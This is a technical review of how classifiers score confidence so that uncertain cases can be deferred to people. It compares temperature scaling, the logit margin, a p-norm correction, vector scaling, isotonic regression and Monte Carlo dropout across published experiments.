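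Real networks do have such tails. On EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the runner-up's weight in the MSP formula. Temperature scaling cut their combined weight to 0.005 times the runner-up's, and the p-norm cut it to 0.024 times. They argue that the p-norm is the better remedy, because a temperature low enough to suppress the tail may also suppress plausible alternatives near the top.

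Centring lets developers who can see only a network's probabilities compute the same p-norm score, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits by one constant per input, which centring removes. However, the score is not a probability, so an operator has to find the threshold from held-out data and cannot derive it from the costs of errors and deferrals. The score is also useless for a network with two outputs. After centring, the two logits are equal and opposite, so every input scores 2^(−1/p).

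### Results on 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva applied the corrections to 84 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. They tuned each correction on 5,000 images and tested it on another 45,000, repeating this for ten random splits. EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16 show the range of outcomes. VGG16 is older and less accurate, but its uncorrected confidence scores already did well at ranking errors below correct predictions.

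| Score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit, uncorrected | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest logit, centred and divided by p-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the p-norm score cut NAURC by about 62%, from 0.440 to 0.169. The network could then keep 55% of cases at a 2% error rate, which it could not reach with MSP at any coverage. The tuning goal also mattered a lot, since the temperature that best fitted the labels achieved only about a third of this reduction in NAURC. No correction helped VGG16, and both the margin and the p-norm made it slightly worse.

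Of the 84 networks, 58 improved by a worthwhile amount. The different corrections largely helped the same networks. The average reduction in NAURC, with anything below 0.01 counted as zero, was 0.069 for the p-norm score, 0.058 for the temperature tuned for AURC, 0.055 for the margin and 0.037 for the temperature tuned for likelihood. More elaborate formulas did no better than the p-norm score. A temperature that varied with each input's entropy, which requires tuning two numbers, reached 0.063. Smaller trials on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of pets also favoured the p-norm. Much of the gain remained when the test images differed from the tuning images.

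The correction also affects which network a developer should choose. Galil and colleagues had found almost no relation between a network's accuracy and how well MSP ordered its errors. After correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC was close to perfect. Some of that correlation arises because AURC depends on accuracy, but NAURC also varied much less across networks and tended to be better for the more accurate ones. Among these 84 networks, the most accurate is therefore usually also the best for deferral once its score is corrected.

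An independent test supports the logit margin, at least for images. In *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), replacing MSP with the margin on ImageNet lowered NAURC from 0.542 to 0.246 for a version of CLIP, a network that matches images to written labels, and from 0.256 to 0.161 for EVA, an ordinary classifier. On Amazon product reviews, MSP was slightly better, at 0.368 against 0.376 for the margin.

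Heng and Soh also prove that MSP is optimal when it equals the true probability that the prediction is correct. For the margin to be optimal, nearly all the probability must also lie with the top two classes. Otherwise the margin can give different scores to predictions that are equally likely to be wrong. With an accurate MSP of 0.6, the margin is 0.4 if one other class holds the remaining probability and 5.0 if a hundred classes share it equally. The margin can beat MSP only where the network's probabilities are inaccurate, so its success on images is evidence that they often are.

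Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can refine the ordering but hold that it does not fundamentally improve the uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the experiment behind this view, on three networks trained on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved their calibration but left the gap to an ideal ordering almost unchanged, while retraining methods and groups of five networks did better. These results are compatible with those of the ImageNet study, because the CIFAR-100 experiment used temperature scaling as a calibration method, and the likelihood-tuned temperature was also the weakest correction on ImageNet. The three CIFAR-100 networks may also resemble VGG16 in having little to correct. The paper attributes its result to temperature scaling being monotone, meaning that it cannot reorder cases, but this is not strictly true with 100 classes.

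A different objection, from Shin and Kim (2026) in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, is that no score computed from the logits consistently beats MSP, because all of them miss the same information. The last hidden layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 numbers. A small change to these numbers affects MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction, so MSP does not reflect small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it. Shin and Kim propose measuring how typical the hidden features are of the predicted class and combining the result with MSP.

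The word "consistently" is fair, since 26 of the 84 networks did not gain. But the argument about the blind spot applies to MSP more than to logits in general. Shin and Kim note that a network with 768 features and 1,000 logits may lose nothing in going from features to logits, and that the loss occurs when MSP compresses the logits into a single number. A margin or a p-norm score compresses them differently, and on EfficientNet-V2-XL the p-norm score recovered much of what MSP had lost, raising AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87. Features may still add something beyond that, but Shin and Kim's survey of earlier work does not settle the question, because the logit-based scores they list as failures do not include the margin, the AURC-tuned temperature or the p-norm.

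### Tuning data and the fallback to MSP

Any correction with a number to tune needs held-out data, but the p-norm score needs little. It came close to its best performance with fewer than 500 images on ImageNet, which is less than one for every two classes, and with fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. When Cattelan and Silva reduced the ImageNet tuning set from 5,000 images to 500, the p-norm score's average gain fell only from 0.069 to 0.067, while the gain from an AURC-tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. The p-norm score has an advantage because the developer compares only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, whereas a temperature search chooses among hundreds of values and can more easily overfit a small sample.

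Setting p to 5 or 6 for every network gave an average gain of 0.068, practically the same as tuning p for each network. Setting p to 2, which gives the ordinary length of a vector, gave a gain of only 0.015.

The developer still has to decide whether to correct the logits at all. Because the margin and the p-norm perform worse than MSP on networks such as VGG16, Cattelan and Silva recommend computing AURC on the tuning images with and without the correction, and keeping MSP unless the correction improves AURC. Tuning the temperature for AURC already includes this comparison, as long as T = 1 is among the values tried. With unlimited tuning data, the chosen score could never be worse than MSP, but a small sample can lead to the wrong choice. The average gains above leave out this risk because they count any loss as zero.

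*One Score, Two Decisions* proves that we cannot tell from the scores on unlabelled cases whether switching from the top score to the margin will help, so this decision requires labels. The proof constructs two situations with identical scores and 50% accuracy. In the first, the correct predictions are exactly those with the larger margins, and in the second, they are exactly those with the larger top scores. At half coverage, the margin gives perfect accuracy in the first situation and 50% in the second. The same construction works for MSP and any correction that selects a different half of the cases.

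### Underconfidence and label smoothing

In the experiments, the networks that gained from the correction were underconfident, with confidence spread over a wide range and below their actual accuracy. The useful temperatures are consistent with this, since they were below 1, which raises confidence. Networks that gave many images an MSP above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well and gained little. These results contradicted Cattelan and Silva's initial expectation that the correction would work by curbing overconfidence. They had supposed that unusually large logits would mark regions where the network had overfitted and was often wrong.

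The training recipe seems to matter more than the architecture. MNASNet 1.0, a small network for mobile devices, had a NAURC of 0.183 with MSP and did not improve with the correction. For MNASNet 1.3, a larger network of the same family, the correction lowered the NAURC from 0.327 to 0.183. Cattelan and Silva suspected label smoothing and mixup, two common training techniques that replace definite labels with softer ones.

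Label smoothing takes a small share α of each label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the network trains towards a probability of 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Smoothing often improves accuracy slightly, and many ImageNet recipes include it by default.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested the suspicion by training networks from scratch and varying only α. They used two architectures for ImageNet and a third for labelling every pixel of street scenes. Smoothing made deferral worse in all three, and more smoothing made it worse still. The smoothed networks often made slightly fewer errors at full coverage but more errors once the system deferred a substantial share of cases. When at most 1% error was allowed on ImageNet, their coverage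 was close to zero. In one street scene, a smoothed and an ordinary network both mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was very confident.

The harm is puzzling at first, because smoothing lowers the target for every case by the same rule. A network that learned its smoothed targets perfectly would order all cases correctly. Xia and colleagues trace the problem to cases that the network has not learned well. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds a downward push on the logit of class k equal to

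α × (qₖ − 1/K)

where qₖ is the true probability of that class. Take two predictions with the same MSP, one with a true 95% chance of being right and the other with only 40%. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push on the winning logit is 0.095 for the first and 0.040 for the second. Training therefore lowers the winning logit more when the prediction deserves its confidence, and the poor predictions move up in the ranking.

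If this is correct, wrong predictions from a smoothed network should have higher winning logits than correct ones with the same MSP. Xia and colleagues found this pattern on test images, but no clear difference in networks trained without smoothing. The p-norm score uses this pattern. In the table of imaginary inputs, the second and third have similar MSPs, and the p-norm gives the lower score to the one with the larger logits. As the theory predicts, the p-norm brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones, which it barely improved.

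The same reasoning probably explains why the margin and a low temperature also help. If two inputs have the same MSP but one has a much higher top logit, the rest of that input's probability must lie mostly with classes whose logits are close to the top one, because classes with logits near zero get little probability by comparison. That input therefore usually has a smaller margin.

Xia and colleagues have a point when they call the underconfidence account incomplete. Underconfidence is an average over all predictions, and a network can be very underconfident while still ordering every case correctly. Explaining bad ordering requires identifying what happens differently to right and wrong predictions. Underconfidence is better understood as a symptom that label smoothing produces alongside bad ordering, so it is a useful sign that a network may be repairable.

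The evidence for the 84 networks themselves is less direct, because nobody has retrained them without label smoothing. Xia and colleagues did not check every model, but they found label smoothing in the public training code of several families that order their errors badly, including EfficientNet, EfficientNet-V2, Swin and ConvNeXt. Galil and colleagues had listed some of their best vision transformers as trained with smoothing, which would count against the theory, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm this in the original papers or code.

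The case against mixup is weaker. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Training recipes often combine it with label smoothing, so their effects are hard to separate in published networks. Xia and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and others in which mixup could harm error detection, but they trained their own networks without it and left its effects for future work.

Label smoothing also harmed deferral in two-class problems. Xia and colleagues trained small networks on bank marketing records, online shopping sessions and film reviews with a strong α of 0.6. AURC was worse in all three, although the smoothed film-review network had the lower error rate. No correction in this family can undo this, because temperature scaling and the margin preserve MSP's ordering of two-class cases, and the centred p-norm gives every such case the same score. The developer would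 have to retrain without smoothing or find a score that uses more than the logits.

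## The case for vector scaling

A temperature treats all classes alike. If a network names one class too often and another too rarely, dividing every logit by the same number leaves the imbalance in place. Vector scaling corrects each class separately. It multiplies the logit of class k by a weight wₖ and adds an offset bₖ:

zₖ′ = wₖ × zₖ + bₖ

The softmax turns the new logits into probabilities, and the largest probability is the confidence score. Like temperature scaling, vector scaling needs only one pass through the network, but it can change the predicted class, which temperature scaling cannot do.

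Chuan Guo and co-authors proposed vector scaling for neural networks in 2017, alongside temperature scaling and matrix scaling, in which every new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The three methods differ mainly in how many numbers the developer has to fit. In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (2021), Silva Filho, Song and colleagues describe such methods as extensions of Platt scaling, an older technique that fits the slope and midpoint of a logistic curve to the scores of a two-class classifier.

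| Method | New logit of class k | Numbers to fit, K classes | 3 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zₖ / T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | wₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K | 6 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | Σⱼ Wₖⱼzⱼ + bₖ | K² + K | 12 | 1,001,000 |

Vector scaling reduces to temperature scaling when all classes have the same weight and there are no offsets. Matrix scaling reduces to vector scaling when each new logit depends only on the old logit for the same class.

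### How the fit corrects each class

The developer picks the weights and offsets that minimise the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels on held-out data. This loss is convex in the weights and offsets, so an optimiser that runs for long enough cannot get stuck in a poor solution. At the minimum, each class satisfies two equations, with sums over the held-out examples:

Σ pₖ = number of examples in class k

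Σ pₖzₖ = sum of zₖ over the examples in class k

The offset enforces the equation for the count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out photographs show foxes, but the network's fox probabilities add up to 150. Fitting then lowers the fox offset until the probabilities add up to 100. An offset can also adapt a network to new class frequencies, but here it corrects the network's own errors. Temperature scaling does not satisfy either equation for individual classes. It makes the two sides of the equation for the weights equal only when summed over all classes, so an excess for foxes can cancel a shortage for dogs.

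For a network with the classes cat, dog and fox, fitting vector scaling might leave the weights at 1 and give the offsets (0, 0, −1).

| Logits for cat, dog, fox | Prediction and confidence before | Prediction and confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | cat, 0.67 | cat, 0.79 |
| 0.5, 0, 2.2 | fox, 0.77 | fox, 0.56 |
| 1.5, 0, 2 | fox, 0.57 | cat, 0.55 |

Before the correction, a system with a confidence threshold of 0.6 keeps both the cat prediction (0.67) and the fox prediction (0.77). Afterwards it keeps only the cat prediction, which now has the higher confidence. Temperature scaling could not have reversed their order. The top logit exceeds the other two by 1.7 and 2.2 for the fox prediction but by only 1 and 2 for the cat prediction, so the fox prediction has the larger logit margin and the higher MSP at every temperature.

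Vector scaling can change how cases rank by confidence even in a two-class network, which temperature scaling never does. Suppose the network predicts class A for one patient with a gap of 1 between the logits, and class B for another with a gap of 1.2. An offset of −0.5 for class B changes the gaps to 1.5 and 0.7, so the first patient now has the more confident prediction. If the two classes have equal weights, patients whose predicted class doesn't change keep their order within that class, so the effect is much like setting a separate threshold for each predicted class.

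### Networks that misjudge some classes more than others

This is useful only if real networks' confidence errors differ between classes. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, produced such errors deliberately. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 after giving random labels to 30% of the training images in half of the classes. On clean test images from those classes, its average confidence was 62.7% and its accuracy 68.9%. For the untouched classes, confidence was 78.1% and accuracy 76.8%. Because the network was underconfident on the classes with random labels and slightly overconfident on the rest, any single temperature that improves calibration for one group worsens it for the other.

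A further experiment removed 90% of the training images from half of the classes. The network was then overconfident by 33 percentage points in the depleted classes and by 7 in the full ones. Few real datasets divide this cleanly, but rare classes and unreliable labels are common, and both tend to affect some classes more than others.

For the networks with noisy labels, Zhao and colleagues compared vector scaling with temperature scaling and with a compromise of their own, which fits a separate temperature to the held-out examples in each predicted class. The compromise never changes a prediction. "Worst class" in the table is the highest ECE of any predicted class, measured on the test images.

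| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Worst class | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% | 87.0% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 71.5% | 3.6% | 32.7% | 87.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Vector scaling | 72.8% | 3.3% | 18.3% | 87.3% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| One temperature per predicted class | 71.5% | 3.2% | 23.7% | 87.0% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Temperature scaling barely reduced the calibration error of the worst class on CIFAR-100, while vector scaling halved it. Chance inflates the per-class errors on CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class, but the pattern is even clearer on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000. The experiment measured calibration, not selective risk, so it supports the premise of vector scaling more than its value for deferral.

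Zhao and colleagues were surprised that overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 1.3 points. They report that accuracy rose for the clean classes but fell for the noisy ones, where it was already lower. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would miss the drop.

### New predictions or only a new score

The prediction for the third photograph in the cat and fox example changes from fox at 0.57 to cat at 0.55. The developer must therefore decide whether to adopt the new predictions or use the fitted probabilities only to score the old ones.

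If the fitted probabilities are good, adopting the new predictions from vector scaling is the natural choice, since Chow's rule predicts the most probable class whenever it doesn't defer. But the deployed classifier then differs slightly from the one the developers tested, so they have to measure its accuracy again, overall and for each class.

A hospital that has approved a particular classifier may prefer to keep its original predictions. The confidence score should then be the corrected probability of the original prediction. For the third photograph, the original prediction is fox, so the score is 0.33. Using the largest corrected probability would be a mistake, because the system would report fox with a confidence of 0.55, which is the probability of cat. With a score of 0.33, the system will almost certainly defer the photograph, which is sensible because the corrected probabilities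 favour cat.

Keeping the old predictions also makes evaluation simpler, because any change in AUROC or AURC then comes from the ordering alone. Most published results for vector scaling use the new predictions, so they also include changes in accuracy.

### Overfitting and the top-versus-all remedy

Two thousand weights and offsets are a lot to learn from a modest held-out set. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le-Coz et al., 2024) used 25,000 held-out images for ImageNet, only 25 per class. A network with 80% accuracy misclassifies about five of those 25. The offset for a class depends heavily on these misclassified images, so a few more or fewer in a random sample can move it noticeably.

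Their results fit this account. On ImageNet, vector scaling left a higher ECE than temperature scaling in five of six network families, although it is more flexible. The vision transformers averaged 4.3% with vector scaling and 4.1% with temperature scaling, and the Swin networks, another transformer design, averaged 4.0% and 3.6%.

Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because a single temperature can hardly overfit 25,000 images and it also left an ECE of about 4%. Le-Coz and colleagues attribute this part of the problem to the loss. For a wrong prediction, the log-likelihood depends on the probability of the correct class and not directly on the confidence in the wrong one. If a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.4 when the correct class has 0.09 and 6.9 when it has 0.001. The confidence score and the harm from acting on it are the same in both cases.

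Their remedy, which they call top-versus-all, replaces the question of which class is correct with the question of whether the prediction is correct. If s is the confidence and c is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the new loss is

−c log s − (1 − c) log(1 − s)

For right predictions this equals the usual loss. For wrong ones it depends only on s, and is 2.3 in both versions of the example. To limit overfitting in vector scaling, they add a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1:

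0.01 × average over the classes of (wₖ − 1)²

They also found it helpful to start the fit from weights equal to 1/T, with T from temperature scaling.

Together, the new loss and the penalty cut the average ECE of vector scaling from 4.3% to 2.0% for the vision transformers and from 3.7% to 1.3% for the EfficientNets. In a test with ResNet-101, an older type of image network, the improved version needed about 15,000 held-out images to outperform temperature scaling fitted with the same loss. The improved version can still change the predicted class.

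### Gains and losses in AUROC

The same experiments include the broadest test so far of vector scaling as a score for deferral. Le-Coz and colleagues took finished classifiers for images and text, fitted each method on held-out data and measured AUROC for errors on the rest, averaging over five random splits. Besides temperature and vector scaling they tested three methods that are useful for comparison:

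- Dirichlet calibration, a form of matrix scaling with penalties to limit overfitting.
- Histogram binning, which sorts probabilities into a few bins and replaces each with the frequency observed in its bin.
- Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw probabilities to observed frequencies.

Binning and isotonic regression were designed for two classes. To extend them to more classes, practitioners usually fit a separate function for each class against all the others and then rescale the results to sum to one.

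The results vary across four networks, including ResNet-50, an image network; ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer; and T5-large, a language model that classifies reviews as bad, neutral or good.

| Network and data | MSP | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Vector scaling with the remedy | Per-class isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
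| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 85.9% | 86.2% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 85.5% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| T5-large, Amazon food reviews | 81.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 85.2% |

For ResNet-50, vector scaling gains five points, but a single temperature gains slightly more. For T5-large, vector scaling gains 4.5 points and a single temperature gains nothing. For ViT-L/16, vector scaling makes the results worse. A count of gains and losses over all 56 combinations of network and dataset with legible figures is more informative than these three examples. The count leaves out two networks for a 10,450-class version of ImageNet.

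| Dataset | Classes | Networks | AUROC rose with vector scaling | AUROC fell | Vector scaling beat temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 26 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Amazon food reviews | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| DynaSent (sentiment) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
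| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 56 | 43 | 12 | 25 |

One MNLI network showed no change. Apart from the loss of 1.5 points for ViT-L/16, every loss was smaller than 0.8 points.

The size of the held-out set relative to the number of classes explains much of the pattern. On ImageNet, most of the gains were in networks that temperature scaling also helped, usually by more. Vector scaling there looks like temperature scaling with some noise from its 2,000 fitted parameters. The exceptions are the three CLIP networks, whose AUROC on ImageNet changed by less than 0.1 point with temperature scaling but rose by between 0.7 and 1.2 points with vector scaling. CLIP scores an image by its similarity to the text of each label and was not trained on this particular list of classes, so some labels probably attract too many images because of their wording, which vector scaling's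 per-class offsets are well suited to correct.

The near-zero changes on DynaSent are weak evidence for or against vector scaling, because the fit seems to have been incomplete. After vector scaling, RoBERTa, another language model, had an average confidence of 93.5% on DynaSent but an accuracy of only 77.7%. Six fitted numbers cannot overfit 11,160 examples that badly, and a finished fit should have removed most of the gap. The optimiser probably stopped too early, and a complete fit might have given better or worse results than those in the table.

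With the top-versus-all loss and the penalty, vector scaling raised AUROC for 48 of the 56 networks and lowered it for eight, seven of them on ImageNet. These changes prevented some of the drops in AUROC, but temperature scaling still did better on 20 of the 26 ImageNet networks. Temperature scaling might have done better still with different tuning, because these temperatures were tuned for likelihood, and Cattelan and Silva had found that tuning for AURC usually works better for deferral.

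### The claim that vector scaling harms deferral

Rabanser and Papernot advise against vector scaling, Dirichlet calibration and histogram binning for deferral. They cite Le-Coz and colleagues as finding that all three "consistently degrade AUROC". This is wrong for vector scaling, which raised AUROC in 43 of 56 cases. Dirichlet calibration also had mixed results, with 38 gains and 17 losses.

The description does fit binning. A single set of bins for the top confidence lowered AUROC for all 56 networks, and separate bins for each class lowered it for 50 of them. With ten bins, the single-set version gives thousands of predictions the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Le-Coz and colleagues single out binning as the method that damages the ordering, even though it gave them the lowest ECE.

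The advice also conflicts with the rest of Rabanser and Papernot's argument. They hold that a method must reorder cases to improve deferral, and vector scaling does reorder them. Their calibration experiments included temperature scaling but not vector scaling, so their only support for the claim is the citation. A narrower version of their advice is defensible, because temperature scaling is simpler and usually better for an ordinary ImageNet classifier with 25 held-out images per class.

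### When the errors themselves change

Even the count of gains and losses should be interpreted with care, because vector scaling changes some predictions and AUROC is strictly comparable only between scores for the same predictions. Dirichlet calibration is an extreme example, as its fit broke down for the CLIP networks on ImageNet. With the top-versus-all loss and penalties, CLIP ViT-B/16 classified only 0.18% of the images correctly, about 45 out of 25,000, yet its AUROC was 84.6%, the highest of any method for that network. The score separated the correct predictions from the rest quite well, but the classifier was too inaccurate to use.

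AUGRC combines AUROC with accuracy, and Le-Coz and colleagues report both. Calculated from their averages, it gives these values for the four networks, with lower values better:

| Network and data | MSP | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Per-class isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.85% | 4.01% | 4.04% | 3.96% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 4.37% | 4.32% | 4.57% | 4.23% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CIFAR-100 | 5.76% | 5.54% | 4.13% | 4.22% |
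| T5-large, Amazon food reviews | 1.80% | 1.84% | 1.43% | 1.38% |

The conclusion about vector scaling stays the same for all four, and only a few small differences among the 56 comparisons change sign. But the source of the gain differs by network. For CLIP, vector scaling raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.1%, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in AUGRC. A developer who kept CLIP's old predictions and used only the new score would lose that part of the improvement. For T5-large, accuracy rose by just 0.1 points, so almost all of the improvement came from better ordering.

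### Why per-class isotonic regression did well

Per-class isotonic regression had the best record of the methods that Le-Coz and colleagues tested, raising AUROC for 50 of the 56 networks, including 25 of the 26 on ImageNet. Applying isotonic regression once, to the top confidence, left AUROC almost unchanged because a rising function preserves order. ResNet-50 stayed at 80.5% with this single function but reached 86.9% with a separate function for each class.

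Le-Coz and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the construction suggests two reasons. Separate functions can correct classes that the network over- or under-predicts, as vector scaling does, and they are not limited to one weight and one offset.

The isotonic functions also remove the long tail of unlikely classes. The function for a class is zero below the lowest probability that the network gave to any held-out example of that class. Suppose ResNet-50 gives its chosen class 0.40, the runner-up 0.05 and each of the other 998 classes about 0.00055. If the fitted functions turn 0.40 into 0.8, 0.05 into 0.1 and the tiny values into zero, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the chosen class 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The tail no longer affects the score, and a low temperature helps in the same way. Rescaling can also separate predictions that the step-shaped functions map to the same value, because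 it depends on the runner-up and any other classes with nonzero values.

The flexibility of per-class isotonic regression also lowered accuracy, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, for all 23 ImageNet networks other than CLIP. Some of its gain in AUROC may come from turning borderline correct predictions into unconfident errors. The method still has the better AUGRC for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16, even with this loss of accuracy included, though for ResNet-50 its lead over temperature scaling is only 0.05 points. For operators who want to read the result as a probability, Silva Filho and colleagues warn that rescaling the separately fitted values to sum to one can spoil their calibration, so a threshold that looks right for one class in isolation may be wrong after the rescaling.

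## The case for Monte Carlo dropout

Temperature scaling, the logit margin and vector scaling all use the logits from a single pass through the network. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) gathers more information by running the network many times on the same input, each time with a different random set of units removed. Its premise is that wrong predictions are more likely than right ones to change when part of the network is missing.

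### How dropout becomes a confidence score

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it switches off each unit in certain layers with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, which is often between 0.1 and 0.5. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. After training, developers normally turn dropout off, so the same input always gives the same output, and scale the weights to compensate for the extra active units.

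MC dropout leaves dropout on after training. The system sends the input through the network M times, drawing a new random set of missing units for each pass. If pₖ(m) is the softmax probability of class k in pass m, the average over the passes is

p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ(m)

Two of the common scores use only this average:

mean top probability = maxₖ p̄ₖ

predictive entropy = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

Two others measure how much the passes disagree. With ŷ for the predicted class, they are

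variance = (1/M) Σₘ (p_ŷ(m) − p̄_ŷ)²

mutual information = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₖ(m) log pₖ(m)

Mutual information is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. It is zero when all passes give identical probabilities. A system defers cases with a low mean top probability or a high value on any of the other three scores.

### Same average, different spread

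Suppose a two-class network makes five passes on each of two inputs. On input A, every pass gives the predicted class a probability of 0.7. On input B, the passes give it 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.13, which also average 0.7.

| Score | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean top probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Average entropy of the separate passes (nats) | 0.61 | 0.25 |
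| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.133 |

If both inputs truly have a 0.7 chance of being right, Chow's rule treats them alike, so the disagreement on input B can matter only where the averages are inaccurate. A developer can check whether it does by taking held-out predictions with averages near 0.7 and splitting them by variance. If 75% of the low-variance predictions are right but only 60% of the high-variance ones, the system should defer the high-variance ones first. If about 70% are right in both groups, variance doesn't help the system choose which predictions to defer at that level of confidence.

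The value of deferring a case may also depend on who receives it. Five passes that all give 0.7 suggest that the input itself is ambiguous, as with a blurred scan, and a radiologist may do no better than the classifier. Contradictory passes suggest that the training data didn't determine the answer, and an expert may well know it. Deferring input B could then be worth more than deferring input A, even though the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on both.

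Researchers often call the average entropy of the passes aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the network has learned). In *Knowing When to Defer*, a study of software that predicts students' answers, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) warn that the two quantities do not always separate so cleanly, and they rank cases by variance and predictive entropy instead.

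Variance also has a weakness when used alone. If every pass gives both classes a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero and the system ranks the prediction among its safest, even though it is no better than a guess. *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier* (Brenzikofer, Monzon and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme example from a network that grades narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans. For moderate narrowing, the network gave the correct grade a mean probability of only 0.62, but the passes differed little, with a median standard deviation of 0.088.

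Variance and confidence still tend to agree on the most confident predictions, because variance cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability. This limit is 0.21 at an average of 0.7 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so a very high average means a low variance. A good result for variance therefore does not prove that disagreement between passes added anything beyond the average.

Some developers combine uncertainty with confidence. For image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) multiplies an uncertainty value u by the lack of confidence, s = u × (1 − c), and reports substantially more efficient deferral. The product lowers the priority of pixels whose predictions vary but remain confident. If u is the variance, input B scores 0.04, but input A, the coin flip, still scores zero, so the product does not help with it.

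### The Bayesian reading and its problems

An ordinary network has one setting of its weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all possible settings, weighting each by its probability given the training data. These probabilities form the posterior distribution, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a large network.

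Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout approximates this average. They considered a simple family of distributions q, in which random columns of each weight matrix are zero, and looked for the member closest to the posterior. Their measure of closeness was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

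−E_q[log p(labels | inputs, weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where the prior is the distribution over weights before any data arrive. Estimating the first term with one random set of missing units per training example gives the usual dropout loss. The second term becomes, approximately, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A developer who has trained a network with both has therefore already fitted the approximation, and each pass with dropout on is a draw from it.

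Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the benefit by gradually rotating an image of a 1 and running a digit classifier 100 times on each of 12 versions. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two classified as 5, the probabilities varied greatly between passes, and Gal and Ghahramani suggest asking a person for the label in such cases. Their classifier used dropout only before its last layer, but their derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights.

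The derivation also has a mathematical gap. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the KL divergence in the argument is undefined, because q puts all its probability on parts of the weight space where the true posterior has none. With the original workarounds, dropout training still optimises a meaningful, well-defined objective, but not the standard Bayesian one.

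Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. They fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. None of these was the true function, so MC dropout gave the true function a probability of zero. This is less serious for deferral than it sounds, because a group of five separately trained networks covers only five functions and can still rank errors well. Their other objection matters more in practice. How much the passes disagree depends partly on the dropout rate (at a rate of zero they never disagree), and the developer chooses that rate, often to improve accuracy.

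Bayesian uncertainty should also shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that MC dropout's uncertainty does not shrink when every training example is copied many times. The copies leave the average training loss unchanged, so training leads to the same weights and predictions vary across dropout passes exactly as much as before.

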